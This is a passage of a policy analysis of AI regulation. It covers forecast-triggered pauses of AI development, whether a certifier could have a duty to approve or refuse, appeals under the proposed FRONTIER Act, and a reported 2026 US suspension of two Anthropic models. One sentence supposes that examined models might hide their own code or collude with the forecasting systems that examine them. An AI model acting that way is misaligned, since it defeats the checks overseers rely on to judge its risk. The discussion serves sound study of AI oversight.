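The rule for ending a pause is the best part of the proposal. The developer could resume once the forecast risk *given resumption* had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period, and a human audit could check its safety in the meantime. The developer would know what it had to achieve, and officials couldn't prolong the pause just because nobody wanted to be responsible for ending it.

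Abaluck leaves the threshold open. He says only that a risk of extinction above 10 per cent within a year would demand immediate action, which hardly anyone would dispute. He does not say how to respond to a 2 per cent risk of a thousand deaths.

Using the highest of several risks as the headline figure, which Abaluck mentions, can also understate the overall risk. If a laboratory faced ten independent risks of 0.9 per cent each, the headline would be 0.9 per cent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or about 8.6 per cent. The forecasters should estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe directly.

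Frequent forecasts would also produce false alarms. Suppose the real risk stays below the threshold all year, but each weekly forecast has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly crossing it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 per cent. Pausing only after two forecasts in a row cross the threshold would cut this chance to about half a per cent, but would add a week's delay in a real emergency. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because a system that misreads a laboratory's code one week will probably misread it the next.

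Laboratories might hide information to avoid a pause, so Abaluck proposes audits, large fines and criminal liability for deliberate concealment. The models under examination might also hide their own code or collude with the systems examining them. He would use forecasting systems from several sources and not tell the laboratories which ones, but he accepts that nobody can prevent all evasion.

He also concedes that a conditional forecast doesn't show what to do, because it leaves out how much a pause would lower the risk. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, another 2026 proposal, would respond more gradually. It would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to safer uses when automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. Even so, its authors aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harm from badly designed regulation.

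The sealed explanations create a problem for appeals. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer facing an order may see everything the Secretary relied on. A laboratory that had to pause because of a number, without seeing the reasoning behind it, could not correct a mistake or fix the danger. The regulator would have to show the laboratory at least the part of the explanations that concerned its own work.

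### Could a certifier have a duty to sign?

If a forecast triggers the decision automatically, the official who announces it has a ministerial duty, like a county board certifying an election. American courts can enforce that duty within days because the law supplies three things that are mostly missing for AI:

| Requirement | County election | AI model in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed standard | The candidate with the most valid votes wins | No agreed limit on catastrophic risk |
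| Facts an official can check | Precinct returns and ballot counts | Whether the tests took place, but not whether the forecast is right |
| A separate forum for challenges | Recounts and court contests | Courts can review procedure, but nobody can recount a risk |

Governments can write fixed standards, as China's pass marks for chatbots show, but standards about catastrophes tend to rest on undefined words. Khan finds that OpenAI's proposal relies on the term "severe risk" for evaluations, whistleblower protection and liability without defining it. Two of the four dangers the proposal covers, loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves, have no accepted measurement. Definitions can take years even in an older field like cybersecurity. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan writes that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident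 that companies must report.

A legislature could avoid the problem of measurement by requiring an official to certify any system whose risk a licensed evaluator reports as below 1 per cent, since anyone can check whether the reported number is below that threshold. But the evaluator would then decide which systems are certified, and the official's signature would add nothing. Banking regulators did much the same when they tied rules to credit ratings.

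An evaluator's finding would also be harder to challenge than an election result, which can be checked by recounting the ballots. A second evaluator can repeat the first one's tests and may catch an error, but if it reports 0.6 per cent where the first reported 2 per cent, there is no similar record to show which is right.

Even if all three requirements were met, the argument for compelling a signature would be weaker than it is in elections, where a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a mistaken certificate. With AI, the reverse is closer to the truth. Wrongly delaying a model deprives people of its benefits until the developer can release it, but a wrongly approved model may be impossible to recall.

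A duty to refuse is therefore much easier to defend than a duty to approve. The law could require the certifier to refuse if a required test is missing, if the model on sale isn't the one the evaluator examined, or if the evaluator's forecast is above the threshold. An official can check each of these, and a court could enforce the duty as quickly as New Mexico's court enforced the one in Otero County. If the model passes all three checks, the certifier would still use judgement, as Konrad and colleagues' six conditions also allow. Developers would reasonably worry that the certifier might never decide, so it should have a deadline and have to publish its reasons for refusing.

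### Appeals and new evidence

How a developer should appeal against a refusal depends on its complaint. If the developer says that the evaluator had a conflict of interest or skipped a required step, a court can decide. If it says that the tests were wrong, the agency should choose a second evaluator at random to repeat them. A developer that accepts the 2 per cent forecast but considers the 1 per cent threshold too strict should take its case to the legislature.

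Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can appeal an order, but nobody can appeal the Secretary's decision not to issue one. State attorneys general can request the IVOs' reports and referrals and can sue a developer that breaks the reporting rules, but they can't make the Secretary act.

Evidence will also change after a model goes on sale. Suppose the agency approved a model with a forecast of 0.5 per cent, and a researcher reports a way around its safeguards. The risk is 2 per cent if the report is right and still 0.5 per cent if it is wrong. The probability-weighted average passes the 1 per cent threshold once the report has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The agency should then suspend the model while it investigates, even if it thinks the report is probably mistaken. It should need stronger evidence to revoke the certificate permanently, because by then it will have had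 time to test the claim.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The developer would have another seven days to respond, and the IVO seven more to judge the response. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. But the bill creates no certificate to revoke, so only an emergency order could take the model out of use.

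The US government has already forced one suspension. On 12 June 2026, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department relied on export controls. The concern was a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5's use for cybersecurity tasks, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position.

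The company announced on 30 June that the department had relaxed the controls, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The government may have been right to act quickly on a reported weakness, but outsiders couldn't tell what it had found or what Anthropic had to change.

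An order under the FRONTIER Act would have to state its basis, the criteria for lifting it and any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Yet an 18-day suspension would end before any court could review it, except on constitutional grounds, because the bill allows ordinary court review only of final orders. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the emergency procedure as the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could try to avoid the procedure altogether by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreigners.

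An expiry date on certificates would make new evidence easier to handle. Officials have to show that something is wrong to revoke a certificate, but when one expires, the developer has to show that the model is still safe enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the restriction expires instead. Developers can sell a model with no time limit unless there is an order against it, and even a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes the case again.
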